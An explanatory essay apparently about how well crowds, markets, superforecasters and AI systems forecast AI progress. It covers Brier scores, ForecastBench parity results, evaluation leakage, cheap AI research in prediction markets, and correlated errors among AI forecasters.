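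These scores are much worse than the Community Prediction's score across all the site's questions, which was 0.127 according to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. AI questions may be harder. Metaculus calculated that even if its AI forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, they would have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

Always saying 50% is also easy to beat. If only 30% of the questions had resolved Yes, someone who knew only that could have said 30% every time and scored 0.21. A better test would compare the crowd with a simple rule like this.

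Forecasters did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier scores of every forecast of the form "the answer will be below x". The Community Prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the allowed range. These results are useful as history, but they cover questions that resolved before most of the recent progress in AI.

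In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term risks. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering many subjects) and QuaLITY (a test of understanding long passages). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* repeats that finding and reports new forecasts that are also low. The typical forecast for 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, was modest, though a quarter of superforecasters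 expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems.

Those newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that began in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the June 2026 round, which asked about AGI and the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The panel's reports on these subjects give forecasts but don't score their accuracy, so they don't yet show whether forecasters were still too cautious about AI benchmarks in 2025 and 2026.

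The wording of a survey question matters as much as that of a contract. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after critics objected to how it had presented one result, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. For that result, people had predicted how others would later judge AI progress. People who expect a quarter of the judges to call progress rapid don't necessarily see a 25% chance of rapid progress.

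Speculators ought to help most when forecasters share a bias. Averaging more forecasts removes individual mistakes, but not one that everyone makes. In a market, anyone who expected faster progress could have raised the forecast by buying underpriced contracts.

None of these studies compares a market with a poll on the same AI questions, so it is unknown whether traders made the forecasts more reliable. Manifold's market on Humanity's Last Exam and Good Judgment Open's question can't be compared fairly either, because the first was about 2025 and the second is about 2026. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* offers the nearest substitute, using 64 questions on all subjects that appeared on both sites. It gives Metaculus a Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, where lower is better. The questions were not a random sample, and Manifold's traders were using play money.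 The result is some evidence that a crowd without traders can match a small market, but it doesn't show which would have been more accurate about AI.

### AI systems level with the best forecasters

Since 2024, AI systems have taken part in both the polls and the markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test of AI forecasts. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

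The test has two halves. In one, software generates questions from data on subjects such as the economy and armed conflict. The other takes questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a forecasting program at the research organization RAND. By May, AI systems had matched superforecasters on the data questions. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

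However, the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The institute estimates how they would have done on later questions and acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots in four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals led every time, although luck could explain one of the leads. In the last tournament, they led by about 20 Peer points, which means they typically gave about 22% more probability to the actual outcome, such as 61% where the bots gave 50%.

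As of May 2026, the professionals were still ahead of individual AI models on Metaculus, but that ranking left out systems that add forecasting software to a model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that, with this software and two more months of progress, the best systems would score about 31 points in July, against 36 for the professionals. On that trend, the systems would match the professionals in about six months.

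Direct competitions between people and AI systems have been too short to show which forecast better. In the spring Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer Cup, the same system was around fortieth.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because most of Metaculus's direct comparisons used older models, while ForecastBench compares newer systems with old human forecasts. By mid-2026 the best AI systems were probably close to the best human forecasters and still improving. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) for using people and AI together. It has an obvious interest in that answer, but Dana and colleagues' results are a reason to take combinations seriously.

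Tests on future events are more trustworthy than tests on past events, because a model's training data may already include the past outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that training on forecasting questions can leak answers too. A model trained on questions in date order may learn facts that help it answer later ones.

Neither ForecastBench nor the Cup tests AI questions alone. Astral Codex Ten asked two systems about a US–China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers, and they put its probability at 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, who hopes for such a treaty, decided that the question was too different from those the systems had forecast well. That may be wishful thinking, as the author half admits, but the systems have no record on such questions to disprove it.

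### Cheap research or copied prices

A detailed forecast from the company FutureSearch took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. At that price, correcting small markets becomes worthwhile. In the earlier example of a contract priced 10 cents too low, a trader had to buy 5,000 contracts to recover $500 of research. An $8 forecast requires only 80. Even if only one forecast in five finds such an error, buying 400 contracts in that market would cover the cost of all five.

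Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which means the money doubled about every 13 days. The founder has a product to sell, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to report their results. The founder also said that the AI had taken most of the easy profits and that rivals with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. Under Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, profits should shrink in this way when research becomes cheap.

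Profits are also better evidence of original research than a high place on a leaderboard. Suppose a contract trades at 60 cents when the true chance is 70%. A machine that copies the price earns nothing by trading. But if it enters 60% in a scored poll, its expected Brier score is 0.22, compared with 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. It gets three quarters of the possible improvement over the 50% forecast without doing any research on the event.

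ForecastBench lets entrants use tools and added context, and many of its questions come from sites that publish a crowd forecast. A system can therefore start from a price that traders set, and its ranking doesn't show how much of its accuracy came from the traders. Averaging each system's forecast with the market price, as Dana and colleagues did with people's beliefs, would help show this. If the average is more accurate than the price, the system has added something. Gu and colleagues cited a test in which several AI systems forecast better than the market, which suggests that some systems already add something.

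Trading profits can mislead as well, because a program may earn money just by reacting to news before people do. In the Manifold markets that Chen and colleagues studied, programs made 17% to 20% of purchases, excluding those by a market's creator. Such programs can be much simpler than an AI forecaster, so their share of trading doesn't show how much research they contribute.

If many traders use the same few AI models, they may also make the same mistakes. Averaging n equally good forecasts, whose errors have correlation ρ, leaves a fraction

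ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

of one forecast's error variance. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.2, averaging removes 72% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.8, it removes only 18%. FutureSearch and Preseen gave similar answers, 7% and 8.8%, when Astral Codex Ten asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. That could mean that both are right or that both relied on similar models and sources.

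For an obscure AI question, a sponsor may not need a market. Buying an $8 forecast every week costs about $416 a year, and the sponsor doesn't have to attract gamblers whose losses would pay for it. The sponsor can also ask a question that no exchange could settle, though nobody could then score the answer.

Private information is the main thing a sponsor can't get from machine forecasts. A machine can process every published test result in minutes, but it has no access to an AI company's unreleased results. If an employee trades on those, the machine may have no evidence of them until the price moves.
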